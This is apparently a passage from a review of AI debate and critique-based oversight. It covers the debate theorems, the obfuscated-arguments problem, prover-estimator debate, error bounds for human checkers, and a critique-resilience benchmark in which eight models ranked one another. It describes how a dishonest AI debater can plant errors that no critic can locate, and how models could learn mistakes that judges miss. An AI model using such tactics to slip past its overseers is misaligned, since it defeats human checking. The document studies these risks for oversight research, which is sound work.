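- She says 6 from 50 to 74, which is right, and 5 from 75 to 99, where there are 4. Bob again picks the second range.
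- They continue in this way until Alice has to claim that a particular number is prime, say 95. The judge divides by 5, and Alice loses.

The judge only had to add a few numbers and test one of them. Alice could have put the false prime somewhere else, but because her total was wrong, at least one part of every split had to be wrong.

Disputes outside mathematics can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reviewer claims that a function in a large codebase returns the wrong value on some input. The code's author traces the function step by step. The reviewer objects to one library call, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up which version it runs.

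Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. Whether debate works with people depends on whether it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie, which they regard as an empirical question.

### How much the honest side has to compute

The theorem also gives the honest side unlimited computing power. In the example with primes, Bob had to know the right count for every range. That is easy below 100, but for numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, too many for an honest critic with a real computer to carry out.

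Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed this requirement for a smaller class of problems. In their simplest protocol, one debater writes out an entire computation of T steps, some of which may require a human judgement. The other debater points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side's effort grows roughly in proportion to T, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements needed to decide the debate does not grow with T.

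They also cover judgements that vary from person to person. Suppose an AI model is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes a study as flawed. It has to state how likely a person is to agree, say 3/4. If the opponent objects, the judge polls human raters, and the model wins if close to 3/4 of them agree.

The number of raters is still independent of T, provided that small changes in people's judgements cannot add up to a large change in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K, the largest factor by which the conclusion can magnify such a change. The number of judgements can be large even though it doesn't depend on T. With K = 1, the constants in the printed protocol require about 20 million judgements to settle one objection. The constants are there to make the proof work, and the Lean version has different ones,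 so this figure doesn't estimate what a practical system would need. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether ten raters would be enough.

Marro and colleagues cite this paper as formal support for having people rule on single alleged errors. It supports the claim that settling one local dispute can be enough to judge an answer of any length. However, the theorem assumes an honest critic who always finds an error if there is one, and critics in a benchmark may miss errors. It also requires an argument written out so fully that a person with enough time could check all of it, and many answers leave out steps.

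### What the theorems assume

The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

1. **Optimal play.** The honest side always finds the best move, including the location of any error.
2. **Checkable steps.** Every dispute can be narrowed down to something the judge is able to check.
3. **A judge who does not err.** The judge always rules correctly on that last point.

Together these assumptions set the detection rate to 1 and the chance of rejecting a right answer to 0.

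The third assumption is partly a matter of definition. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate define correctness by human judgement, so the judge cannot be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow judgements to be random, but leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

Occasional random mistakes do limited damage. The judge has to assess only one step, so a 5% chance of misjudging any given step means a 5% chance of a wrong verdict, even if the argument has a million steps. Consistent mistakes are much worse, because a dishonest author can choose where to put the error. If people always misjudge one kind of step, the author needs only one false step of that kind, and the judge will approve it even when an honest critic points to it.

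Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect AI models to make this problem worse, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Their concern is judgements that people can get consistently wrong, such as what an experiment implies about a model's safety, rather than checking algebra. They add that debate has no good method for combining pieces of evidence that share weaknesses, so a judge could rule correctly on every piece and still reach the wrong overall conclusion.

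### Errors that nobody can locate

The first assumption fails in a way that better judges cannot fix. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no solution to it.

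Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and all of them look equally plausible. An honest critic knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but not which step is wrong. If the critic challenges one step at random, the chance of finding the error is 1 in 1,000, so the judge will almost certainly see a correct step and rule for the author. Even if the critic can challenge 20 different steps, the wrong answer survives 98% of the time.

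Halving doesn't help this critic, because it has to guess in every round which half contains the error. An honest server can compute the right state at any midpoint, so it knows which half that is. The critic needs ten correct guesses in a row to reach the right step, so its chance is again about 1 in 1,000.

A calculation can prove that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 (7 × 13) is not prime. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of this one, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but no known method can factor all such numbers in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can therefore claim that the product of two huge primes is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that each range contains none. Both debaters know that one of these assertions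 is false, but neither can say which.

Under the rules of Marro and colleagues, a critic could still win this debate by attacking the conclusion instead of a step. The Miller–Rabin calculation is a witness that the number is not prime, and a judge with a computer can check it. The problem remains when the judge cannot check the critic's reason for doubt, such as a specialist's experience with similar claims.

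Letting critics win by saying that there must be an error somewhere would not work either. They could say the same about a correct argument of 1,000 steps, and the judge couldn't tell which argument was flawed. Letting them object that an argument is obscure wouldn't solve this, because every step of an obfuscated argument may be clear.

### Letting the critic be uncertain

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a partial solution. The critic estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong and no longer has to find the error.

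Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim the same way, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly. At every level, if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction Alice predicted, she earns a reward and Bob loses the same amount. At the last level, the person's judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

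Suppose Alice splits the 1,000-step argument with one unlocatable error into ten parts, each part into ten smaller parts, and each of those into ten steps. Bob says that the whole argument is certainly wrong, but that each of the ten parts has a 0.9 chance of being right. These estimates are consistent if exactly one part contains the error. He gives each smaller part a 0.99 chance of being right, and each step a 0.999 chance.

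Alice picks a step and bets that 0.999 is too low. She gains 1 − 0.999 = 0.001 if the step is right and loses 0.999 if it is the wrong one. Her chance of picking the wrong step is 1 in 1,000, so on average she gains nothing, and Bob avoids losing without knowing where the error is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that something similar holds in general. Whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power than she does and whose estimates she cannot usefully tell apart from the truth. The bound on Bob's computing power is moderate only if each claim has few subclaims, because it contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. For q = 10, this factor is about a billion. The proof also constructs Bob using right answers known in advance, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not how to find him in practice. The hope is that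 training AI models on such debates will produce one.

This hurts honest provers. Suppose all 1,000 steps are right, but Bob gives the same estimates as before. Alice can now bet safely, but she still gains only 0.001. The difference between an honest Alice and a dishonest one is tiny, because Bob can reject the whole argument by very slightly doubting every step.

To exclude such cases, the theorem requires the honest argument to be stable. Suppose the true answers to the subclaims are changed at random, each with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, for every ε and however the changes depend on one another. When ρ is small, slight doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to strong doubt about the conclusion.

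Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a conclusion decided by a majority of studies. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. To overturn the majority, someone has to discredit at least 2 of the 8. Discrediting 2 of them at random changes each favourable study with probability 1/4 and always overturns the conclusion, so ρ = 4. If Bob wants to deny the conclusion outright, he has to doubt at least one favourable study by 0.25 or more. Alice picks that study and gains at least 0.25 when the judge confirms it.

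In a proof, every step has to hold. If a claim depends on ten subclaims, changing one at random affects any given subclaim with probability 1/10 but always invalidates the conclusion, so ρ = 10. The number of debates needed before training can distinguish honest from dishonest provers grows like ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. For the 1,000-step proof this gives 10³ = 1,000 debates, about as many as a critic would need to find the error by picking steps at random. So the protocol has no advantage over random checking for the kind of argument on which Marro and colleagues tested critique-resilience. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that proofs are likely an example of arguments that depend too precisely on their parts. They suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for less exact evidence.

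The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many debates. It implies that well-trained provers usually answer correctly, but the result of a single debate is only loosely related to whether the answer in that debate is right.

The theorem had to be corrected because the original preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main proof. Three of the present authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

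### When a person carries out the checks

Zhang and colleagues replaced the unerring judge with a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In their analysis of September 2026, an AI model defends a fixed claim and a person checks parts of it, rejecting the claim as soon as a check fails. Two separate bounds describe each check:

- u is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly;
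- e is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

A false claim is sure to fail only if the person makes no mistake and the check exposes the problem, which happens with probability at least e(1 − u). Its chance of passing is therefore at most

b = 1 − e(1 − u).

This assumes the worst about human error, namely that every botched check lets the false claim through.

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/b, and a failed check sets it to 0. A false claim passes each check with probability at most b, so its score cannot rise on average. Such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so a person who accepts only at 20 will accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, however the AI model adapts its replies. For an error rate of δ, the threshold is 1/δ. The probability that the claim is right also depends on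 how plausible it was to begin with, so the score alone does not give that probability.

One of their examples is matrix multiplication. An AI model claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C. To check this, the person picks a random column t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which is much less work than multiplying A by B. For example, let

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (2 0; 1 2) and C = (4 4; 10 9),

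with semicolons separating the rows. The last entry of C should be 8. With t = (0, 1), the two results are (4, 8) and (4, 9), which exposes the error. With t = (1, 0), both are (4, 10), and the wrong answer passes. Of the four possible columns, two expose the error. For matrices of any size, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2, so u = 0.5.

If the person carries out 99% of checks correctly, then b = 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, and each pass multiplies the score by 1.98. The scores after the first five passes are 1.98, 3.92, 7.76, 15.4 and 30.4, so the score crosses the threshold of 20 on the fifth pass.

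More checks would make false acceptance rarer, but each check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the AI model gives an adequate reply 99% of the time, a true claim passes one check with probability at least 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98, and five checks with probability at least 0.90. With six checks, that lower bound falls to 0.89. Zhang and colleagues aim to accept at least 90% of true claims and at most 5% of false ones, and in their version of this example, only a review with five checks is guaranteed to meet both targets.

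They compare this with a person who multiplies the matrices in full. That check is exact, so u = 0, but it takes more mental effort. They assume the person gets it right 93.8% of the time, which allows false acceptance in up to 6.2% of cases and misses the target. The comparison depends on this assumed figure. When they halve the assumed mental effort, full multiplication also meets both targets.

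If the conference schedule has 100 requirements and violates one, a random check misses the violation 99% of the time. With e = 0.9, each pass multiplies the score by only 1.009, so the organiser needs 332 passes to reach 20. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes all of them is 0.9³³², which is practically zero. Checking each requirement once, with enough care, would be far better.

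An organiser would normally check suspicious entries first. Zhang and colleagues allow this, but give such checks no credit when their chance of catching an error is unknown. If only one check in five is random and the organiser follows hunches in the rest, the number of passes needed rises from 332 to 1,663. A critic who searches a proof for errors works almost entirely by following hunches. This probably finds errors much better than picking lines at random, but no value of u for it holds for every possible proof. Under this analysis, surviving such a critic therefore provides no guaranteed evidence that the proof is correct.

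The value of e is also unknown for real people. Zhang and colleagues chose theirs for illustration, and no human took part in their simulations. An average success rate from an experiment would not be enough to establish e, because e has to hold for every reply the AI model might give, including accurate replies worded in a way that the person is likely to misread.

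## A benchmark experiment without an answer key

The theorems about debate assume a critic who plays perfectly, or a check with a known chance of success. Marro and colleagues tried critique-resilience without either, using ordinary AI models. Eight models wrote mathematics questions for one another, searched one another's answers for errors and judged the alleged errors. People ruled only when the model judges disagreed. An answer stands until a challenger shows that it is wrong, so Marro and colleagues compare the method to a courtroom in a summary for lay readers.

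### From question to ruling

The model that writes a question (the author) also looks for errors in another model's answer to it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The author writes a question in a given area of mathematics, together with its own full answer.
2. All seven other models attack the author's answer, and they may also object that the question is ill-posed. One upheld critique voids the question. The author then writes a new one, with at most five attempts.
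3. Another model, the answerer, tries the question. If it fails to produce an answer, the author wins.
4. The author either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or submits a critique of it.
5. The two models debate the critique for up to five turns each, and either can concede early.
6. The six models that are not involved vote on the critique. A unanimous vote is final.
7. If the vote is split, a person reads the critique, its witness and the debate, and rules on it.

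Models also review their own questions, answers and critiques before submitting them, and revise them up to five times. A model that rejects every version of its own answer counts as having failed to answer.

Step 2 prevents authors from winning with impossible questions. An author that asks for a proof of a false statement has to supply a proof itself, and any of seven critics can refute it. This step may also favour easy questions, since a hard question fails if even one critic persuades the judges to uphold a mistaken objection to the author's answer. If each critic had a 5% chance of doing that, about 30% of sound questions would fail on a given attempt.

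The judges choose from a list of detailed rulings. Two uphold the critique, because it is right or because it mixes right and wrong points. Three reject it, because there is no error, the flaw is trivial, or the answer is wrong in a different way from the one alleged. Under the last ruling, an answer can win even though the judges know it is wrong. Marro and colleagues give the example of a critic who calls a proof circular when the real fault is a missing case.

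An answerer confirms the critique by either conceding the point or repairing the answer. When the answerer concedes, a judge can therefore rule as instructed without following any of the mathematics.

An author whose only goal is to win should never accept an answer. Accepting gives the answerer the win, and so does a rejected critique, so the author loses nothing by objecting. The models in the experiment nevertheless accepted about two thirds of the answers they received. If developers trained models to win this game, we would expect many more weak objections, and the judges would matter far more.

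### The ranking formula

The ranking treats each pairing as a game between an answerer and a question:

Pr(answerer wins) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here β is the answerer's strength, α is the author's strength, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 1/2 at 0 and approaches 1 for large positive numbers.

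Suppose β = 2, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.4. The difference is 1.1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹·¹) ≈ 0.75, so the answerer should win three times out of four. If the same author writes a harder question with δ = 1.5, the difference is 0 and the answerer's chance falls to 0.5.

A program finds the values of β, α and δ that best explain the observed wins and losses, without anyone labeling the questions as easy or hard in advance. It penalizes extreme values, because otherwise a question that every model answered successfully would get a difficulty of minus infinity. Marro and colleagues then convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

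The author's strength α combines two skills, writing hard questions and finding errors. Suppose the judges never make mistakes. An author wins 40% of its games if 80% of the answers to its questions are wrong and it finds half of the errors. It also wins 40% if half of the answers are wrong and it finds 80% of the errors.

Giving each model one score for writing questions and another for finding errors would not separate the two skills, because the same model does both jobs in every game. Raising a model's first score by 1 and lowering its second by 1 would leave every prediction unchanged. Separating the skills would require several models to criticise the same answer. Marro and colleagues warn that α is meaningful only within the protocol.

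### What the eight models did

Four of the models were among the strongest available at the end of 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale. The other four were older or weaker: Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and GPT-3.5. Each model had to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, from number theory to statistics. That makes 352 questions and, with seven models answering each one, 2,464 pairings of a question with an answering model.

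The four strong models eventually produced a valid question in every area. The weaker ones often did not, and GPT-3.5 managed only 8 out of 44. This left 271 questions and 1,897 pairings, which ended as follows:

| What happened | Pairings | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The answerer gave no answer | 78 | Author |
| The author accepted the answer | 1,201 | Answerer |
| The panel unanimously upheld a critique | 566 | Author |
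| The panel unanimously rejected a critique | 10 | Answerer |
| People upheld a critique | 27 | Author |
| People rejected a critique | 15 | Answerer |

The last two numbers follow from the totals of 671 wins for authors and 1,226 for answerers. They add up to 42, while Marro and colleagues report that 44 of these critiques were sent to people, a difference too small to matter here.

The people who ruled on critiques had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence. A second person reviewed rulings made with low confidence, and a third settled disagreements. People ruled on 186 claims, including those from preliminary experiments and earlier attempts at questions. The work took about 90 hours, or about half an hour per claim if that total covers all 186. That is much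 less time than solving a research problem takes, but far more than checking one substitution in a polynomial.

### How good the ranking is

Marro and colleagues compared their ranking of answerers with the same models' scores on three mathematics contests. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations were 0.85 for AIME 2025, 0.83 for BRUMO 2025 and 0.82 for HMMT February 2025.

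Most of the agreement behind these high numbers comes from one large gap between the strong and weak models. In all three contests, the four strong models scored above 80% and the other four scored below 30%. A ranking that puts the strong models first and orders each group at random has an average correlation of about 0.76 with a contest. The experiment's ranking does slightly better. It would be hard to show much more with only eight models, whose scores within each group are often close.

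The win rates have the same pattern:

| | Questions by the four strong models | Questions by the four weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Strong answerers | won 509 of 528 (96%) | won 380 of 380 (100%) |
| Weaker answerers | won 97 of 704 (14%) | won 240 of 285 (84%) |

Marro and colleagues also fitted the formula to four fifths of the questions and used it to predict the results on the rest. It predicted 92.2% of the outcomes correctly, while always predicting a win for the answerer would be right 64.6% of the time. A much simpler rule, which predicts that weaker models lose on strong models' questions and that answerers win otherwise, is right in 1,736 of the 1,897 pairings, or 91.5%. The formula gives graded probabilities, which the simple rule does not, but its correct predictions come mostly from the gap between strong and weaker models.

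There is little evidence for comparing the models within the strong group. The four models lost only 19 games between them, and 15 of those losses were on questions by GPT-5.2, which GPT-5.2 itself never had to answer. The formula allows for this by giving GPT-5.2 a high α, but that adjustment is estimated from very few losses.

The ranking of authors is also fragile. GPT-3.5 ranks above Llama 4 Maverick and Phi-4 as an author, although it won only one of its 56 games in that role.

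Many of the questions were textbook level. The strong models answered nearly all of them successfully, and people with the right training could probably have checked many of the answers in full. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure runs and produces sensible rankings on easier material, but it doesn't show how the procedure would perform on answers beyond anyone's understanding.

### A judge who always upholds

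Marro and colleagues consider their findings on weak judges the most striking. The rankings barely changed when weak models replaced people as final judges. From this they infer that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

A second comparison seems to support them. Marro and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, to grade the answers and critiques. By its grades, GPT-3.5 answered 15.7% of questions correctly but agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.3% of critiques. This would mean that a model can be very good at recognising errors even if it is very bad at solving problems.

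The baseline for interpreting these results is a judge who upholds every critique without reading any. Of the 618 critiques submitted, the panel upheld 566 and people upheld another 27, so this judge would have agreed with the final rulings 593 times, or 96% of the time.

So an accuracy of around 95% on critiques like these is no evidence of skill. The other figures that Marro and colleagues publish point the same way. Besides each model's rate of agreement with GPT-5.4, they report its F1 score, which combines two rates for one of the possible verdicts, here "positive": how often a positive verdict is right, and how many of the true positives it catches. If a model always gives the positive verdict and is right in a share a of cases, its F1 score is

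2a/(1 + a).

For a = 0.953 this is 0.976, exactly the score reported for GPT-3.5. The formula also matches the other seven models' scores to within about 0.001. The published numbers give no clear evidence that GPT-3.5 could tell a valid critique from an invalid one, although they are rounded and so don't prove that any model gave the same verdict every time. GPT-3.5 also had the second-highest agreement rate of the eight, above GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which would be odd if the rate measured mathematical ability.

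The comparison between 15.7% and 95.3% is therefore misleading. A model that always gives the same response will fail almost all mathematics questions, but it can score about 95% at judging critiques when almost all of them have the same correct verdict. A fair test would include as many invalid critiques as valid ones, so that always giving the same verdict would score 50%.

The rankings were stable for a different reason. People ruled on about 44 of the 1,897 outcomes, or 2.3%. Replacing them with a judge who upheld every critique would have reversed only their 15 rejections. Replacing the whole panel with such a judge as well would have changed 25 outcomes in total, too few to move rankings based on 1,897 games by much.

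The rankings changed very little. With five of the eight replacement judges, the correlation with the original ranking of answerers was 0.976, which for eight models means that two neighbours swapped places. With the other three, including GPT-3.5, the order stayed the same. The choice of final judge therefore hardly matters under these conditions, which is useful for anyone who wants a cheap benchmark, but this does not show that the weak judges were good.

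One result does suggest some skill. In the final experiment, people ruled on 61 claims, including 17 about the questions or the authors' own answers. The eight models agreed with people on 53 to 57 claims, and GPT-3.5 agreed on 57. People rejected at least 15 claims, so a judge that upheld every claim would have agreed with them on at most 46. GPT-3.5 therefore rejected at least 11 of the claims that people rejected.

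This is better evidence than the 95.3%, but it comes from only 61 claims. The people and the models read the same debates, in which a concession could decide the ruling. The screen where people entered their rulings also had a panel of automated evaluations, so the models' verdicts may have influenced the people's rulings.

The split votes were probably not the hardest cases either. Marro and colleagues counted a vote as split even when all the judges rejected a critique but gave different reasons. Because there were three ways to reject a critique, one that every judge considered invalid could easily be sent to a person for a ruling. This may be why rejections are common among the human rulings but rare among the unanimous votes.

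The correlations with contests and the predictions on new questions would be almost the same if every critique had been upheld automatically. These results are therefore evidence about the critics, who mostly objected to weak models' answers and accepted strong models' answers, rather than about the judges' skill.

### Who was judging whom

Another problem with generalizing from GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 to people and future models is that GPT-3.5 rarely had to judge a dispute about a strong model's answer. The strong models lost 19 games in total, and judges rejected 25 critiques. Even if every loss came from a critique and every rejected critique was aimed at a strong model, only 44 of the 618 critiques would have concerned a strong model's answer. For GPT-5.2's answers, the maximum is 27.

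In a typical dispute, a strong model had found an error in a much weaker model's answer, and the judges only had to side with the stronger model. A mathematician assessing a future AI system would often face the opposite case, in which the system defends a subtle mistake and argues better than the mathematician. People may also respond to a debate differently than weak models do.

The lay summary by Marro and colleagues describes the rankings as stable even when human judges are weaker than the systems they judge, which goes further than the experiment. The weak judges in the experiment were AI models, and the human judges were qualified people working on questions that were often at textbook level.

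### One critic for each answer

An author's own answer had to survive seven critics, but an answerer's answer faced only one, the question's author. Of the 1,226 answers that won, 1,201 won because this critic accepted them, and no judge looked at them. By the definition, these answers are critique-resilient against a single model.

How much an answer's survival means depends on which model wrote the question. None of GPT-3.5's 176 answers to questions by the four strong models survived, but 54 of its 87 answers to questions by the other three weaker models did. The weaker models' questions may have been easier, or the critics may have missed more errors in the answers. The ranking formula cannot separate these explanations because it uses a single number, α, for both.

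GPT-5.4's grades help to separate them. The table below compares these grades with the number of answers that survived, including each model's answers to its own valid questions. The published figures don't make clear whether GPT-5.4 graded exactly the same answers, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Answers that survived, of 271 | Share that survived | Share right according to GPT-5.4 |
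|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 269 | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 267 | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 265 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 264 | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 152 | 56.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | 111 | 41.0% | 39.1% |
| Phi-4 | 107 | 39.5% | 31.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62 | 22.9% | 15.7% |

The two shares are fairly close, which is good evidence for the protocol. Without a reference answer, its share was within about 2 percentage points of a much stronger grader's for five of the eight models, and it ranked all eight in nearly the same order.

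For Llama, Phi-4 and GPT-3.5, noticeably more answers survived than GPT-5.4 graded as right. If GPT-5.4's grades are correct and cover the same answers, at most about 69% of GPT-3.5's survivors were right, even if no right answer failed. For the strong models, the share could be 98% or more. The difference comes from the starting chance p in Bayes' rule. Critics may have caught around nine in ten of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, but it gave so few right answers that the remaining wrong ones made up a large part of the survivors.

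GPT-5.4 is also a model, and nobody checked its verdicts against an answer key. It could share blind spots with the models it graded, particularly GPT-5.2, an earlier model from the same company. The table therefore shows agreement between two fallible methods.

### Survivors that contradict each other

One way to detect wrong answers that survived criticism, without knowing the right answer, is to compare two models' answers to the same well-posed question. If the answers are incompatible, at least one is wrong, so if both survived, the procedure has accepted a wrong answer.

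Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare all pairs of surviving answers to the same question. Of 3,779 pairs, 160 were incompatible, or 4.23%. The rate depended strongly on the models involved:

- Between GPT-3.5 and any other model, it ranged from 14.5% to 18.3%.
- Between Llama 4 Maverick and the four strong models, it was 6.0% to 6.6%.
- Among the four strong models, it was at most 0.4%, with 3 incompatible pairs out of 1,570.

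The 4.23% is the share of pairs that are incompatible, which differs from the share of surviving answers that are wrong. Suppose all eight models' answers to a question survive and one is wrong. The wrong answer contradicts the other seven, so 7 of the 28 pairs (25%) are incompatible, although only one of the eight answers (12.5%) is wrong.

Each strong model's answers contradicted 9 of GPT-3.5's 62 surviving answers, probably the same 9 each time. All three incompatible pairs among the strong models involve Gemini, so a single Gemini mistake could account for them. By this reasoning, about 28 wrong answers, or about 2% of the 1,497 surviving answers, would be enough to explain nearly all of the 160 pairs: 9 from GPT-3.5, 10 from Llama, 6 from Phi-4, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Gemini.

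The true number is likely to be higher, because the test misses any mistake that both answers share. If all eight models make the same error, their answers agree and there are no incompatible pairs. This matters most for the strong models, which may share mistakes as Kohli's nine judges did. Near-zero disagreement among them could mean either that they are almost always right or that they make the same mistakes.

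The test can also miss a bad proof of a true statement, because an answer with an invalid argument may not contradict a valid answer that reaches the same conclusion. GPT-5.4's grades suggest that such cases were common. If the grades are right, at least 40 surviving answers were wrong, which is well above 28. The number is more than 80 if GPT-5.4 also graded the authors' own answers.

The contradictions thus give a rough lower limit on false acceptance, but no upper limit. The lower limit depends on GPT-5.4 recognising contradictions correctly.

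### Running the questions again

Marro and colleagues respond to doubts about the critics by saying that anyone can rerun the old questions with stronger critics, see which answers now fail and recalculate the ranking. An ordinary benchmark can also be corrected, but only after somebody finds an error in the answer key.

This is a good reply to the worry that current critics miss errors, because it can raise c, the chance that a critic finds an error, without requiring people to read whole answers. It helps less with errors that every available model overlooks, and it doesn't help when a judge rejects valid critiques.

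They also cite the contradictions as evidence that stronger critics let fewer wrong answers survive. But the published rates compare strong and weak answerers, and strong models may contradict each other less simply because they make fewer mistakes. To measure the critics' effect, we would have to keep the answers fixed and change only the critics, as running the questions again would do.

The existing models could be used for a version of that test. Each of the 1,201 accepted answers has faced one critic, and the other models could criticise them too. This should be affordable, since the whole experiment, including preliminary studies, cost about $2,300 in model fees. The extra critiques would show how many errors the first critic missed and provide the data needed to score question-writing and error-finding separately. They would also add to the number of mistaken critiques, which would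 make the judges' skill easier to measure.

Marro and colleagues say they use weak models as judges because nobody can yet study the evaluation of superhuman systems directly. Using a substitute is reasonable, but it should reproduce the difficult part of the problem. A harder version of the experiment would have GPT-3.5 judge balanced sets of valid and invalid critiques of strong models' answers, with both sides arguing well.

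They also tested whether the results depend on the wording of the instructions. In one version they removed the guidance on question quality, and in another they did not tell authors that other models would check their answers. With questions from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, seven answerers and GPT-5.4 as the only judge, the average rank correlation between the versions was 0.93. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to these changes, though much of the agreement again comes from the same strong and weak groups.

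More broadly, Marro and colleagues argue that answer keys are imperfect too, and that their own procedure records each alleged error for others to inspect. The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues supports the first point. The second holds for the 618 critiques but not for the 1,201 accepted answers, where no error was alleged. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that models could learn to make mistakes that judges with limited time do not detect.

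## Experiments on judges who know less than the debaters

The theorems about debate assume a judge who rules correctly on the last disputed point. In the benchmark of Marro and colleagues, almost every critique was valid, so the judges had few chances to make mistakes. Measuring a judge's skill requires disputes whose right answer the judge does not know. Several teams have run such experiments, which let us check whether the judge ruled for the right side.

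### Consultancy and the early experiments

A judge might do better after a debate simply because any expert help is useful. Experimenters therefore usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer and the judge may ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant scores 50%. Consultancy resembles the common way of training AI models on human approval, where a person rates an answer that nobody argues against.

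Experimenters also have to give the judge less information than the debaters, and the early studies did this with long reading passages. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people write one- or two-turn debates about hard comprehension questions. The debates did not significantly help judges who had not read the whole passage. In 2023 Michael and colleagues hid the passage from the judges and found that debate beat consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

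Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the passage from the judge, but had AI models argue. A strong AI judge was right 75.6% of the time with debate, compared with 92.5% for a judge who could read the passage. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

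When the passage is hidden, debaters can help just by quoting evidence that the judge has never seen. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton also tested judges that were weaker models than the debaters but saw everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, which included mathematics, coding and logic, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A judge who has the whole answer but cannot check all of it is much closer to these weaker judges than to a judge who cannot see the passage.

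### People who read a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people who were not experts. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The participants, recruited online, chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterward, and were told not to look anything up.

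One pair of statements concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The debater defending the true statement cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976.

The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

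| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), with a rough 95% interval of 7 to 26 percentage points. But the debate group happened to start lower, and its final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 points, with an interval of −6 to 24.

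People's changes of mind are better evidence that debate helped. After a debate, 35% of the people who were wrong changed their minds, but only 11% of those who were right did. After consultancy, the shares were 41% and 44%, so people who were wrong were about as likely to switch as people who were right.

The improvement is probably smaller than 16 points. Two other groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read debates and answered again before discussing them with anyone. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points with an interval from about 5 to 16. The final accuracy is clearly better than guessing, but these judges were still wrong about two times in five.

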